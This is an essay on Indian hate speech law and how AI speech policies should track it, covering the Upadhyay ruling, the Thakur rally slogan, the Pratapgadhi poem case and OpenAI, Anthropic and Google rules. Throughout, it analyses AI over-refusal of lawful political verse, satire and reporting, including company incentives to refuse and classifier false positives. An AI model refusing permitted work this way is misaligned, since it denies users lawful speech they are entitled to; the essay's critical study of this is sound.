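The Karnataka bill has not become law. The Governor, Thaawarchand Gehlot, sent it to the President of India instead of signing it, as Star of Mysore's *Hate Speech Bill* (2026) reported on 2 February. One of his main objections, according to The News Minute's *Karnataka Governor withholds assent on Hate Speech Bill, sends for Presidential assent*, was that the definition of hate speech was too broad and vague. Justice Nariman had struck down section 66A partly for vagueness, so the objection is serious. Writing after the April judgment, the journalist Saurav Das still described the bill as reserved for the President in *The Supreme Court's Refusal to Act Meaningfully on Hate Speeches*. Unless the President assents, a model should describe the bill as a proposal and not refuse anything because of it.

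### The petitions and the law on the books

*Upadhyay* combined thirteen petitions, two appeals and eight contempt applications against officials. Several petitions from 2020 concerned news reports that blamed Muslims for spreading the coronavirus. Others concerned speeches against Muslims at gatherings in Haridwar and Delhi in December 2021, and two concerned alleged hate speech against Hindus. The lawyer Ashwini Kumar Upadhyay, whose petition gave the case its name, asked the Court to order the government either to control hate speech and rumour-mongering or to carry out the Law Commission's recommendations.

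The petitioners disagreed about what was wrong. Upadhyay argued that the law was inadequate. Nizamuddin Pasha, who represented several other petitioners, said they did not want more legislation and that officials were reluctant to use existing law against powerful speakers. The Election Commission and an association of news broadcasters also said the law had no gap.

Justice Vikram Nath, writing for himself and Justice Sandeep Mehta, held that courts cannot create offences, extend them or prescribe punishments. The Supreme Court had issued its own rules on sexual harassment at work in *Vishaka* (1997), but Nath explained that no statute covered the subject then. For hate speech, he listed provisions in seven statutes, including the criminal codes, election law and rules for cable television, and concluded that legislators had already covered the subject. Legislators remained free to adopt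 the Commission's proposals.

Nath also quoted the Commission's statement that no Indian law defines hate speech. The two positions are compatible, because offences can cover much of the conduct without using the term. For a developer, this means that a list of refusals based on Indian law should name the offences and their elements instead of using the heading "hate speech". That heading could lead a model to apply what it learned from American or European sources, much as the models in von Cossel's German test treated offensive posts as illegal.

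The judgment ends its discussion of the petitions with a long passage on fraternity, a value in the Constitution's Preamble. Nath wrote that hate speech is "fundamentally antithetical to the constitutional value of fraternity" and that the Constitution allows restrictions in the interest of "public order, dignity, and harmony". Of these three grounds, only public order is on the list in Article 19(2), and a two-judge bench cannot add to a list that *Kaushal Kishor* held to be exhaustive. A model that searched the judgment for rules could easily mistake this passage for a statement of the law and start refusing speech because it was undignified or divisive.

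### Enforcement and the contempt petitions

In October 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the police in Delhi and two states to open cases over hate speech without waiting for a complaint. It extended the order to every state in April 2023. The eight contempt petitions accused officials of disobeying these orders.

Nath closed two of the petitions because police had opened cases. He closed two more, one of which listed 55 speeches, because the petitioners had not taken their allegations to the police, and he thought officials could not have hesitated over an offence they did not know about. He gave the authorities in the other four two weeks to respond and scheduled those petitions for 19 May 2026. SabrangIndia objects that his reasoning lets police claim ignorance, although earlier orders had told them to record rallies in sensitive areas. Das adds that four unanswered complaints are hard to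 reconcile with the judges' view that no systemic failure justified continued supervision.

Nath himself attributed the problem to "selective, delayed, or inconsistent application" of the law. This further complicates Boeglin's suggestion that a model should pay most attention to rules that authorities regularly enforce. If the petitioners were right about powerful speakers, the model would learn that ministers may say things other people may not. Under *Amish Devgan*, however, courts should be stricter with influential speakers.

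### The slogan about traitors

At an election rally in Delhi on 27 January 2020, Anurag Thakur, then a junior finance minister from India's governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), led a chant. He shouted "desh ke gaddaron ko" ("the country's traitors"), and the crowd answered "goli maaron saalon ko" ("shoot the bastards"). Protesters, most of them Muslim, were then occupying a road at Shaheen Bagh in Delhi to oppose a new law that gave non-Muslim migrants from three neighbouring countries an easier route to citizenship. Parvesh Verma, a BJP member of parliament, was accused of portraying the protesters as invaders who would enter homes to rape and kill, according to *No Hate Speech Offences In Speeches Of Anurag Thakur & Parvesh Verma* (Jain, 2026).

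The Election Commission temporarily barred both men from campaigning. Brinda Karat, a leader of the Communist Party of India (Marxist), and a colleague asked the police to open a case, and then asked a magistrate to order one. The police told the magistrate that "gaddar" simply means traitor and does not refer to any community, and that nothing connected the speeches with later violence. The magistrate dismissed the request for a different reason, the lack of government permission to prosecute. In 2022 the Delhi High Court upheld that decision.

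On appeal, Nath disagreed with the High Court and held that police do not need permission to investigate, although prosecutors need it before a court takes up the charge. He then dealt with the speeches in three short paragraphs. He wrote that the High Court had independently found that the statements targeted no specific community and did not incite violence or disorder. The judges agreed that the speeches disclosed no cognisable offence, which is one that police can investigate without a magistrate's order. They did not quote the slogan, apply the factors from *Amish Devgan*, or explain why a call to shoot people did not incite violence.

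SabrangIndia argues that the High Court made no independent finding about the speeches. The High Court's judgment supports this criticism, because the court wrote that the "only question" was whether the magistrate had rightly dismissed the complaint. The judgment's explanation of "gaddar" is part of a summary of the police report. If SabrangIndia is right, the only detailed assessment of the slogan came from the police force that had declined to open a case.

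The factors in *Amish Devgan* would have given the judges plenty to discuss:

| Factor | Evidence for an offence | Evidence against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker and audience | A serving minister led a crowd at an election rally | The audience was his own party's supporters, not the protesters |
| Content | The crowd's line calls for shooting | "Traitors" names no religion, and Thakur shouted only the first line |
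| Context | The campaign coincided with a largely Muslim protest nearby | The word could cover the government's opponents of any religion |
| Harm | Within days, Karat reported that a gunman had shot at protesting students | Police said that no attacker had cited the speeches |

On this evidence, ordering an investigation would have been reasonable. The investigation might still have ended without a conviction, especially under section 196, because *Kaloo* requires the speech to involve at least two communities. If "traitors" meant everyone who opposed the citizenship law, there was no second community and the charge would fail. The prosecution would have had to prove that the crowd understood the word to mean Muslims.

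### Critics and defenders of the judgment

Das mainly objects to how the judges handled coded language. He argues that politicians who want to attack Muslims seldom name them, and that the judges assessed the words without considering their audience, context or purpose. He thinks police and magistrates will conclude that inflammatory speech is safe as long as it doesn't name a community. Supreme Court Observer, in its *2026 Supreme Court mid-year review* (2026), also takes the ruling to mean that "gaddaron" referred to no specific community, despite the context. Strictly, Nath attributed that reason to the High Court and agreed with its conclusion, but lower courts may overlook the distinction.

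Other critics focus on what happened to the speakers. A column on QOSHE, *On hate speech, Supreme Court verdict narrows the law’s scope* (2026), notes the common complaint that India's legal process is itself a punishment, and asks whether it can also ensure that powerful people go unpunished. Das cites India Hate Lab, a monitoring group that recorded 1,165 hate speech events in 2024, over 74% more than in 2023. The increase supports the case for better enforcement, but it doesn't show whether any particular slogan was a crime, and the group's definition of hate speech may not match section 196.

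Defenders of the judgment can rely on the separation of powers. A criminal offence takes away people's liberty, so elected legislators should define it in public. A speech crime invented by judges would also lack the statute that Article 19(2) requires, though Nath did not make this argument. This defence is a good answer to Upadhyay's request for new rules, but not to Karat's appeal, because she asked the judges to apply offences that Parliament had already enacted.

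The finding on the slogan needs a free speech defence instead. Bhushan, in *SC Hate Speech Ruling Casts Long Shadow On Minorities*, concedes that someone unfamiliar with the events of 2020 might read the ruling as support for a high threshold, but calls that reading disingenuous in context. The argument deserves more credit than he gives it. "Traitor" is a common political insult, and if police could decide which community a word secretly meant, they could use that power against the government's critics too. The Delhi High Court warned that routine investigations under these sections would produce thousands of cases to settle political scores. But this defence is much stronger for the word "traitors" than for the call to shoot them.

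### From "not an offence" to "write it"

Suppose a campaign worker asks a model to write a chant for tomorrow's rally in which the leader shouts "traitors" and the crowd answers that they should be shot. In its 2026 ruling, the Supreme Court saw no cognisable offence in nearly the same words. A model that applied the ruling literally, and had a duty to help with any speech that no valid law forbids, would write the chant.

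That reasoning gives the ruling too much weight. The Supreme Court's finding about two speeches in 2020 does not settle every later use of the same words, because the speaker, the crowd and the state of the city might be different. *Amish Devgan* is also still good law, because one two-judge bench cannot overrule another.

The finding also addressed a limited complaint, in which Karat relied on offences of enmity, religious insult, mischief and intimidation. She did not list the separate offence of encouraging more than ten people to commit a crime, which applies whatever the victims' religion. Under the decision procedure drawn from the public order cases, the model would check whether the chant tells people to act and whether the act is a crime. Shooting people is a crime, so the model could decline without deciding who the traitors are. The same test would cover a call to shoot journalists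 or landlords, which section 196 might not cover because neither group is a religious, linguistic or caste community.

A lawyer for the campaign worker could reply that rally chants exaggerate, that nobody who leads one expects gunfire, and that encouraging a crime requires a guilty state of mind. The model cannot rule out this defence, and under *Shailabala Devi*, the pamphlet case, missing facts favour the speaker. But the missing facts in that case concerned an excited mob that might have made heated rhetoric dangerous. Here the chant itself calls for violence, and the user has said that a crowd will shout it. The model can offer a chant without the call to kill, which calls the same opponents traitors and demands that they resign or that voters defeat them. That chant would still be harsh and probably unfair.

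The fact that a court would acquit everyone at tomorrow's rally doesn't mean a model should write the chant. A judge who finds no offence decides that the state may not punish the speaker, not that the words were harmless or that anybody had to help with them. Indian institutions already draw this distinction. According to Punwani (2026), in *Courts And The Hate Speech Dilemma*, the Election Commission barred the BJP leaders because of communal sensitivity and possible risks to law and order, without needing a criminal conviction.

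The slogan is therefore strong evidence against an unconditional duty to answer. A developer who adopts such a duty should make an exception for drafting calls to kill or injure people, and should tell users that the exception is company policy wherever the law is unclear. A global developer may well have a rule against drafting such calls already. The exception gives the company some power over political speech, but it is narrow, and users can see from its wording what it covers. An exception for "hate speech" would give the company much more power, because the company would have to decide what the term meant.

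A model could also make the opposite mistake of refusing whenever the slogan appears. A journalist may need the exact words with a translation, a teacher may want to explain the case, and a novelist may need a crowd to shout them. None of these users is asking for help leading a chant. The model should give the words, the date and the setting, and report the legal outcome accurately. It should not tell the journalist that a court convicted Thakur of hate speech, or that the Supreme Court approved the slogan.

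Coded language is harder to judge when nobody calls for violence. Das recalls that the Prime Minister described Muslims as "infiltrators" in the 2024 election campaign. A user who asks for a speech against infiltrators may mean people who crossed a border illegally, an ordinary political subject, or may mean Muslim citizens. A model that checked only for the name of a community would write either speech, while one that always took the word to mean Muslim citizens would refuse a large part of the debate on migration. Unless the user's other instructions, such as a line about a neighbourhood's mosques, make it clear that the target is Muslim citizens, the model should write about illegal entry without accusing citizens.

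The rubric for testing the rally chant would depend on which judgment its writers followed. A grader who had read only the three paragraphs in *Upadhyay* might mark a refusal to write it as over-refusal, while one who followed *Amish Devgan* and the law on encouraging crime would mark the refusal as correct.

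## The Pratapgadhi poem: one law, several readings

Graders who disagree about the rally chant are at least choosing between rulings of one court. But the police, a High Court and the Supreme Court can read the same words differently, as they did with a short Urdu poem in early 2025. A developer then has to decide whose reading counts as Indian law.

### From a wedding video to a criminal case

Imran Pratapgadhi is a poet and a Congress member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament. On 29 December 2024 he attended a mass wedding in Jamnagar, a city in Gujarat, and afterwards posted a 46-second video of it on X with a poem recited in the background. Justice Abhay S. Oka gives the poem's text in *Imran Pratapgadhi v. State of Gujarat and Anr* (2025), the Supreme Court judgment that ended the resulting case. The poem's speaker addresses "those who are blood thirsty" and promises to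 meet injustice with love. The speaker then says that if the bodies of our loved ones threaten your throne, we will bury them happily.

An advocate's clerk complained to the Jamnagar police on 3 January, according to IANS's *SC quashes Gujarat Police FIR against Cong MP Imran Pratapgarhi*. The police registered a first information report (FIR), the record that opens a criminal investigation in India. The FIR listed promoting enmity between groups, harming national integration, two religious offences and encouraging more than ten people to commit a crime. It accused Pratapgadhi of using provocative language about the religion, caste and language of Hindus, Muslims and others, though the poem names no religion, caste or language.

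Pratapgadhi asked the Gujarat High Court to quash the FIR, and the judge first ordered him to say where the poem came from. His affidavit attached a screenshot from ChatGPT and named two well-known Urdu poets, Faiz Ahmed Faiz and Habib Jalib, as possible authors. The government's lawyer later told the Supreme Court that this was entirely wrong. The High Court refused to quash the case on 17 January. Deccan Herald's *'Ae khoon ke pyase baat suno...'* (2025) reported that day that the public prosecutor had argued that the words clearly indicated "the rage to be raised against the throne of the state".

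The High Court judge addressed the merits in one paragraph. He wrote that the poem "certainly indicates something about the throne", that replies on X pointed to a disturbance of social harmony, and that a member of Parliament should be more restrained than other citizens. He also thought the investigation had begun too recently for a court to stop it.

On 28 March, twelve weeks after the complaint, Oka and Justice Ujjal Bhuyan quashed the FIR. Oka read the throne as a symbol for whoever causes injustice, and the poem as advice against violence. He found that the poem did not promote enmity between groups under section 196, because it refers to no groups. He also held that the section requires a guilty intention, which neither the words nor the setting suggested. He called the charge of religious insult "ridiculous", and could not see what crime Pratapgadhi had encouraged ten people to commit.

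The High Court ruled as it did even after quoting at length two of the precedents that Oka used to reach the opposite result. Similarly, the models in von Cossel's German tests kept flagging lawful posts after he gave them the statute and its definitions.

### The strong-minded reader

Oka took his standard from *Bhagwati Charan Shukla*, a 1946 ruling of the Nagpur High Court. The colonial authorities had used an emergency press law to order forfeiture over an article in an English-language party newspaper. Justices Bose and Puranik called the article in part "a blundering and ineffective attempt to ape the poets", but they set the forfeiture aside. In their view, a court must judge the effect of words by the standards of "reasonable, strong-minded, firm and courageous men", not by those of people who "scent danger in every hostile point of view".

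The Supreme Court adopted this test in 1988 for *Tamas*, a television series about the violence of Partition, and again in 2024 for a WhatsApp status that described the date Kashmir lost its special constitutional position as "Black Day". Oka applied it to section 196 and added that nobody should judge words by the standards of people who see criticism as a threat to their power.

Rastogi (2026), in *Poems & FIRs*, points out that these adjectives describe an ideal citizen rather than an average one. A video on X reaches whoever the platform's algorithm selects, including people who are already angry and, in this case, someone alarmed enough to go to the police. Rastogi would still keep the standard, because the alternative gives a veto to whoever takes offence most easily. But he objects that judges have applied a test made for newspapers and public meetings to social media without discussing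 the difference.

The Nagpur ruling offers part of an answer, because Bose and Puranik also considered who actually read the newspaper. Its small readership was politically minded, knew English, and knew that troops and police, not the Governor, had carried out the shootings the paper complained of. The judges idealised these readers' temperament but took their knowledge and circumstances as they were. A specification could likewise tell a model to imagine an audience that doesn't frighten easily, while using whatever the user has said about who the audience is and what has just happened to them. This would not make the chant about shooting traitors acceptable, because a courageous listener can still recognise a call to shoot.

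### Reading before registering

The police had a legal excuse for opening the case, because *Lalita Kumari* (2014) requires them to register an FIR whenever a complaint discloses a cognizable offence, without first checking whether the allegation is true. Oka replied that an officer can't know whether words disclose an offence without reading or hearing them, and that doing so is not a forbidden inquiry.

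India's new code of criminal procedure also lets a police officer, with a senior officer's permission, take up to 14 days to find out whether there is a case worth pursuing. This applies to offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years but less than seven. Oka wrote that this preliminary inquiry is "always appropriate" for speech offences in that range, and that senior officers must normally permit it. An officer who finds no case must tell the complainant, who can then go to the district's police chief and after that to a magistrate. Rastogi describes the inquiry as mandatory, which goes a little further than Oka did.

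This procedure is easier to copy than the standard. Many developers run a fast classifier that flags requests by their vocabulary, and a poem that mentions blood, corpses and a throne would probably be flagged. The developer could treat the flag like a complaint, which starts a second reading but does not decide the outcome. A model would then read the whole text in its original language, name the offence and point to the words that satisfy each element. If it couldn't, it would write the poem. The second reading takes a little more computing time, and it would have cleared Pratapgadhi's poem at the first element of section 196.

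### The film title

In February 2026 Netflix was promoting a police drama called *Ghooskhor Pandat*. "Ghooskhor" means bribe-taker, and "Pandat" is a term for a Brahmin, a member of the highest-ranked Hindu caste group. On 6 February Lucknow police registered an FIR against the director on the orders of Uttar Pradesh's chief minister, according to ThePrint's *Lucknow Police registers FIR against director of 'Ghooskhor Pandat'* (2026). The Wire reported that the police promised "zero tolerance" for anyone who hurt a community's sentiments. The producer, Neeraj Pandey, withdrew the promotional material that day and told the Delhi High Court four days later that he would change the title.

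The Supreme Court took up a separate petition anyway, from an officer of a Brahmin association who wanted the film blocked. At a hearing on 12 February, Justices B. V. Nagarathna and Bhuyan said that if filmmakers used their freedom to denigrate any section of society, "we can't permit it". Film Information's *SC Tells 'Ghooskhor Pandat' Producers to Change Title* (2026) took this to mean that the film could not be released under its old title. A week later Pandey gave an undertaking that the new title would not evoke the old one. The Wire's *'Sensibilities are Fragile'* (2026) reports that the bench made its remark about fragile sensibilities at this hearing, and that Nagarathna also warned audiences against becoming "over-sensitive". She questioned how anyone could be sure what a film contained before its release.

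When the government's lawyer suggested that the dispute was over, Bhuyan answered, "Don't prevent me from expressing my views." The Supreme Court of India's *Atul Mishra v. Union of India & Others* (2026) therefore consists of two documents. In the joint order, the judges praise Pandey's conciliatory response, close the petition and expect all related proceedings, including criminal ones, to end. The order does not decide whether the title was an offence.

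Bhuyan's separate opinion reviews decades of film cases in which the Court sided with filmmakers. One was about *Bandit Queen*, whose critics said naming a rapist Babu Gujjar slandered the Gujjar community. In that case, the Court told censors to judge a film as a whole. Bhuyan then repeats the *Pratapgadhi* judgment's warning against treating a poem or a comedy routine as a source of hatred, and says the warning applies equally to film titles.

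But earlier in the same opinion, he writes that it is "constitutionally impermissible for anybody" to vilify or denigrate a community in speeches, memes, cartoons or visual arts. He also calls the bench's concerns at the first hearing valid. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Disposes Plea Against Netflix Film 'Ghooskhor Pandat'* (2026) links to a report whose headline turns that passage into a general ban. A developer relying on that headline would write a rule against mocking any community, whereas a rule based on the opinion's later pages would allow the film's title. Neither passage binds a court because, as Bhuyan noted, the case needed no adjudication.

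### The pull towards the police reading

A developer that promises its model follows Indian law has to choose which level of the legal system the model should follow. The table shows how each reading applies to two requests: a request for Pratapgadhi's poem, and a screenwriter's request for comic titles about a bribe-taking Brahmin officer.

| Reading | Rule a model would learn | The poem | The titles |
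| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police in both cases | Refuse if a community might complain of insult or provocation | Refuse | Refuse |
| Gujarat High Court | Refuse if public reactions suggest discord, and be stricter with prominent users | Refuse | Probably refuse, given the protests |
| Supreme Court in *Pratapgadhi* | Look for each element of the offence as a strong-minded reader would understand the words | Write | Write, unless the user wants to stir up hatred of Brahmins |

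Legally, the Supreme Court's reading prevails, since it binds everyone below the Court and an FIR is only an allegation. But a company that thinks only about its own costs will find the police reading more attractive. It will refuse a type of request when *p* × *C* > *b*, where *p* is the chance that an answer leads to a police case, *C* is what the case costs the company even if a court later throws it out, and *b* is what the company earns from answering. If, to use invented figures, a case costs five million rupees in lawyers and staff time and an answer earns one rupee, the company will refuse whenever the risk exceeds one in five million. The Supreme Court's standard makes a conviction less likely, but *p* depends on what the police do, and the Jamnagar police opened their case despite decades of favourable precedent.

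Refusals also hurt the company, because users leave a model that won't write political verse. But that loss is spread over thousands of people who rarely complain, while a police case is on record and reported in the press. Training on news archives can add to the bias toward refusal if the archives cover arrests more fully than later acquittals.

A developer can also adopt the police reading unintentionally, for example by asking reviewers to label requests as "legally risky in India". That is a reasonable question for a company's lawyers, but the label also covers lawful speech such as Pratapgadhi's poem. A model trained on those labels will learn to describe legal risk to users as the law. Asking reviewers separately whether police might act and whether the Supreme Court would find an offence would at least distinguish risk from illegality.

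### Refusal before publication

Prior restraint means that the state stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts are usually more suspicious of it, as the Supreme Court was in the 1950 case of the Delhi weekly. India still requires a film to have a certificate before cinemas can show it, but the government must hear the filmmaker before suspending or revoking it. Bhuyan's opinion cites *Nachiketa Walhekar*, a case about a documentary, in which the Supreme Court said that judges should be extremely slow to restrain a creative work.

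A model's refusal also takes effect before anyone else has seen the words. The Jamnagar police acted after Pratapgadhi had posted his video, so the public could hear the poem and the judges could print it in full beside a translation. If a model had refused to write the poem, a court would have had no text to judge by the strong-minded reader standard.

A rule inside a model also affects more people. The Lucknow police pursued one film, but a model's rule applies to every user from the day the company installs it. If people asked a popular model for 100,000 political poems a day and it wrongly refused 2% of them, it would refuse 2,000 lawful requests, more than any police force could investigate. The mistakes would also be alike, because the same vocabulary would trigger them each time. Police stations and judges make different mistakes from one another, so a writer who fails in one place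 may succeed in another.

The comparison is limited because a refusal carries no penalty, and Pratapgadhi could have written or recited the poem without help. Another company's model might also agree to write it. Strictly speaking, only the state can impose prior restraint, and *Kaushal Kishor* leaves unclear what a private developer owes its users. The resemblance is closest for a government chatbot, or for the only model that writes well in a smaller Indian language. It is also closer when officials tell a company what its model must refuse, much as the Indian executive has ordered companies to take down online content.

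A company could adopt some of the safeguards without accepting that it censors anyone. It could record the requests it refuses on legal grounds, name the offence it relied on each time, and have a lawyer review a sample against current Supreme Court rulings. Requests for political verse reveal political opinions, so to protect users' privacy the company should remove names from the record and delete it after the review.

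### Moral guidance and binding rules

Even if a specification adopts the Supreme Court's reading, someone must still identify the rule in the Court's judgments. *Nipun Malhotra* (2024) concerned *Aankh Micholi*, a comedy about a family that hides its members' disabilities while arranging a marriage. One joke calls a speech impairment a "soundproof system". A viewer argued that the film ridiculed disabled people. The Court gave him no relief and ordered no change to film certification, but it advised filmmakers and the certification board.

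In *Jurisprudence of Convenience* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Anmol Jain criticises the judgment for stating inconsistent principles. In paragraph 70 the Court says that creative freedom cannot include freedom to "lampoon, stereotype, misrepresent or disparage those already marginalized". A few paragraphs later it accepts that Article 19(2) lists every permissible restriction. It adds that disparaging language cannot be limited further if the film's overall message justifies it, and that it calls for "caution" if the message does not.

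A model could take three different rules from these passages. If a user asked for a scene in which relatives joke about an uncle's stammer, paragraph 70 would suggest refusing. The statement about Article 19(2) would suggest writing the scene, since no listed offence obviously covers it. The advice about caution might lead the model to write it and ask whether the uncle gets a good line. Jain concludes that paragraph 70 must be *obiter*, a remark unnecessary to the decision and not binding on later courts. That is the most convincing reading, because the Court went on to discuss restrictions, which would have been pointless if the speech had no protection.

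Jain also objects that the Court changes its theory of free speech to suit the target. D. Y. Chandrachud, who wrote *Nipun Malhotra*, had defended a political satire in *Indibily Creative* (2019) by appealing to self-expression and open debate. Jain thinks the difference is that the satire mocked the powerful, while *Aankh Micholi* mocked a marginalised group. A defender could call this distinction sensible, since ridicule does more damage to people whom employers and schools already exclude. But the distinction would not help the petitioner in the film title case, who spoke for a caste with a long history of privilege. Bhuyan's statement protects every community equally, so the guidance in the two cases also conflicts.

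Lawyers deal with this by keeping only the reasons a court needed for its order. By that method, *Pratapgadhi* supplies a usable rule, because the judges had to decide how to read the poem before they could quash the FIR. *Nipun Malhotra* supplies very little that would justify a refusal, and the film title case supplies nothing. A language model that searches judgments for rules will tend to pick moral statements the order didn't need, such as the fraternity passage in *Upadhyay*, because they are short, general and easy to match to a request. Developers should have a lawyer mark which passages are binding before they put any judgment into a prompt or a training set.

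Some judges share Jain's discomfort with guidance. According to ThePrint's *Ghooskhor Pandat to dissent on ex post facto green nod* (2026), Oka and Bhuyan had set aside a Calcutta High Court ruling that advised teenage girls to control their sexual urges, and had said that judges should not preach. In August 2026 Oka, by then retired, argued that it is not for courts to decide what citizens should say, according to Hindustan Times' *Courts can't 'teach or preach' citizens on what to say* (2026).

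### Appeals and company policies

A defender of legal specifications can reply that these disagreements are temporary. Three readings of the poem became one in twelve weeks, and Oka published his reasons for anyone to check. Company policies also produce inconsistent readings (He et al.). A company can resolve these overnight by rewording the rule, but it does so without publishing its reasons as a court does.

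The reply is right that inconsistency alone gives no reason to prefer a company's rules, but it overstates how much appeals help, since they only narrow the disagreements that reach them. Unlike most people who post a poem, Pratapgadhi was a member of Parliament and had a senior lawyer. Pandey had more at stake than most defendants and still gave up his title, so no court ruled on it. On the morning of his undertaking, India TV's coverage of *Ghooskhor Pandat* reported protests and an FIR over another film, *Yadav Ji Ki Love Story*, whose title names a different caste. The timing doesn't prove that the first campaign encouraged the second, but the settlement gave the police in Uttar Pradesh no reason to change their approach.

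Disagreement also remains within the Supreme Court. By July 2025, less than four months after the *Pratapgadhi* judgment, three Supreme Court benches had voiced concern about citizens misusing free speech, according to LiveLaw's *Imran Pratapgadhi v. State of Gujarat*. Such remarks do not change the law, though they may affect how police and lower courts apply it. A specification can follow the courts' order of precedence and treat FIRs and courtroom remarks only as news. If a user asks whether a poem like Pratapgadhi's is legal, the model can say that it is, and warn that the police may open a case anyway.

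## OpenAI's localisation rules: national law against a global policy

A company that runs one chatbot worldwide already has its own speech rules, so it must decide both which reading of Indian law to follow and what to do when that law differs from its policy. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains the company's approach to localisation, which means adapting a global model to one country's language, law and customs. OpenAI offers localised models to governments through its OpenAI for Countries programme, on the grounds that few countries can build a leading model themselves. When it published the policy in February 2026, it was testing a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that follows the local curriculum. Adapting a model to speech law is harder than adapting it to a curriculum, because a country's courts and a company's staff may want opposite answers to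 the same request.

### What localisation may change

OpenAI applies its red lines to every deployment, including those for governments. It will not let its models enable severe harms such as violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out using them for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes", and promises to protect users' privacy.

For products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI also promises that localisation can change how the model words an answer, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". And if the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, it promises to tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it.

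For example, an Indian statute of 1961, as amended in 1990, makes it a crime to publish a map of India that differs from the official survey's maps. Those maps place the whole of the former state of Jammu and Kashmir inside India, including the parts that Pakistan and China control. Suppose a student asks ChatGPT for a map showing who controls each part of the region. If OpenAI concluded that the statute covered the answer, the model could leave out the map, explain that Indian law restricts maps with other boundaries, and describe the areas of control in words. It could not present the official map as showing who controls the territory, because that would misstate the facts.

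The two promises are harder to keep together when the law requires removing an argument rather than a picture. An account of a territorial dispute that leaves out one side's case is unbalanced even if every sentence in it is true. The notice helps, but a student who has never heard the missing argument can't judge how much it matters.

The February policy also omits an exception for "legal compliance" from OpenAI's promise that localisation will not override the binding rules of its Model Spec. The exception is in the Spec itself, among the red-line principles (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the red-line principles unchanged from the previous version. Someone who read only the February policy might expect OpenAI to defend factual balance against a national law. Under the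 Spec, however, the law prevails unless obeying it would cross a red line, and the user gets a notice.

Neither the February policy nor the 2025 Spec explains whose reading of the law counts. The Spec tells the model to stay within "applicable legal constraints", which may depend on where the developer and the user are. For the Pratapgadhi poem, the reading could be the Supreme Court's or the one behind the FIR that the Court quashed. The question has mattered more since October. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on violations of applicable law when it explains the purpose of its highest-ranking rules.

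The October version also has a new default of following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Norms are a poor guide to satire, though, because temple-goers and comedians have different ones. A model that followed the stricter norm would soften or refuse a verse that section 299 allows. A user could presumably override this default by asking for something irreverent.

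Businesses and governments that build products on OpenAI's models have more freedom. OpenAI encourages but does not require them to follow its promises about facts and notices. In the 2025 Spec, objectivity is a default that these developers can override. An Indian ministry could therefore build a chatbot that favours the official position on a dispute, as long as it stayed within the red lines. The Spec's rule about announcing omissions made for legal reasons would not obviously help users, because the ministry's preference is not a legal requirement.

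Localisation can add to the refusals that OpenAI's global rules require, but it cannot remove any of them. A model localised for India would therefore apply the country's speech offences, but it would still refuse requests that OpenAI's rules prohibit, even where Article 19 protects the speech.

*Kaushal Kishor*, which let citizens enforce Article 19 against private parties, could in theory change that. If an Indian court relied on it to order a developer to answer, the law would require an answer, and the exception would work against OpenAI's own rules. The result would still be uncertain, because the 2025 Spec ranks its instruction to obey the law one level below the root rules, which nobody can override.

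### Anthropic and Google on hate, religion and law

*Claude's Constitution* is Anthropic's final authority on how it wants its Claude models to behave. It covers general-access models, and Anthropic says that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. A model built for a government might be one of these. Anthropic explained in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that it had written out its intentions and the reasons for them, but that Claude's answers might not always live up to the document.

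Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI relies on rules of action, whereas Anthropic puts more emphasis on character. In the constitution it published in January, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh many considerations, including creative work, political and religious freedom, the safety of vulnerable groups and the rule of law. The constitution's few absolute prohibitions cover things such as weapons of mass destruction and sexual material involving children. They do not cover hate speech or religious insult, so Claude has to use judgment about a rude verse.

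Anthropic also has a Usage Policy for its customers. Earlier versions banned incitement to violence and hateful behaviour, including on grounds of religion. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes that took effect on 12 November clarify existing rules. A new section groups the bans on fake accounts, fabricated news sites and other deceptive campaigns. Anthropic had found state media outlets and government propaganda offices using Claude for such campaigns, so these rules can restrain a government as well as its critics.

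Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app bar the model from producing calls to attack or kill individuals or groups, and statements that dehumanise people because of a legally protected characteristic. The word "legally" gives national law a role. India's Constitution forbids the state to discriminate by caste, so caste should count as one of these characteristics in India. OpenAI's 2025 list of protected groups names race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability, then ends with "etc.", so the model must infer that caste belongs on it.

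The three companies aim these rules mainly at attacks on people. Section 299 also covers insults to religious beliefs, if they are deliberate and malicious. A joke about Indra's vanity can therefore raise a question under Indian law without insulting any Hindu in a way that would break OpenAI's rule on hateful content.

### Four requests compared

The table compares Indian court doctrine with the companies' rules on four requests. The entries are an interpretation of the published texts, not results from testing the models. The OpenAI column uses the detailed October 2025 wording. Mowshowitz considers the current version similar in practice to the one it replaced.

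| Request | Indian court doctrine | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A speech arguing that farmers are right to block highways | Write it | Unclear, because the rule against encouraging illegal acts favours refusal | Probably write it | Probably write it |
| A comic verse in which the god Indra hires a publicist | Write it | Write it | Write it | Write it |
| A rally chant calling for "traitors" to be shot | Disputed: the Supreme Court saw no offence in nearly the same words, but the law on encouraging crime supports refusal | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
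| A poem like Pratapgadhi's, about bloodshed, love and a threatened throne | Write it | Write it | Write it | Write it |

The companies agree with the courts about the verse and the poem. But OpenAI tells its model not to reproduce copyrighted lyrics in full, and a model that couldn't identify the poem's author might apply that rule if a user asked for the exact poem that Pratapgadhi posted. A careful model would explain that it was refusing because of copyright, not public order.

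On a literal reading of the *Upadhyay* ruling, the chant is the clearest disagreement between Indian law and the companies' rules. Google's rule covers calls to kill any group, so the model doesn't have to decide whether "traitors" means Muslims. OpenAI's rule against encouraging illegal acts gives the same result. Both rules are close to the narrow exception that a model following Indian law would need anyway, so this conflict does little to discredit the companies.

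### Lawful speech that a company refuses

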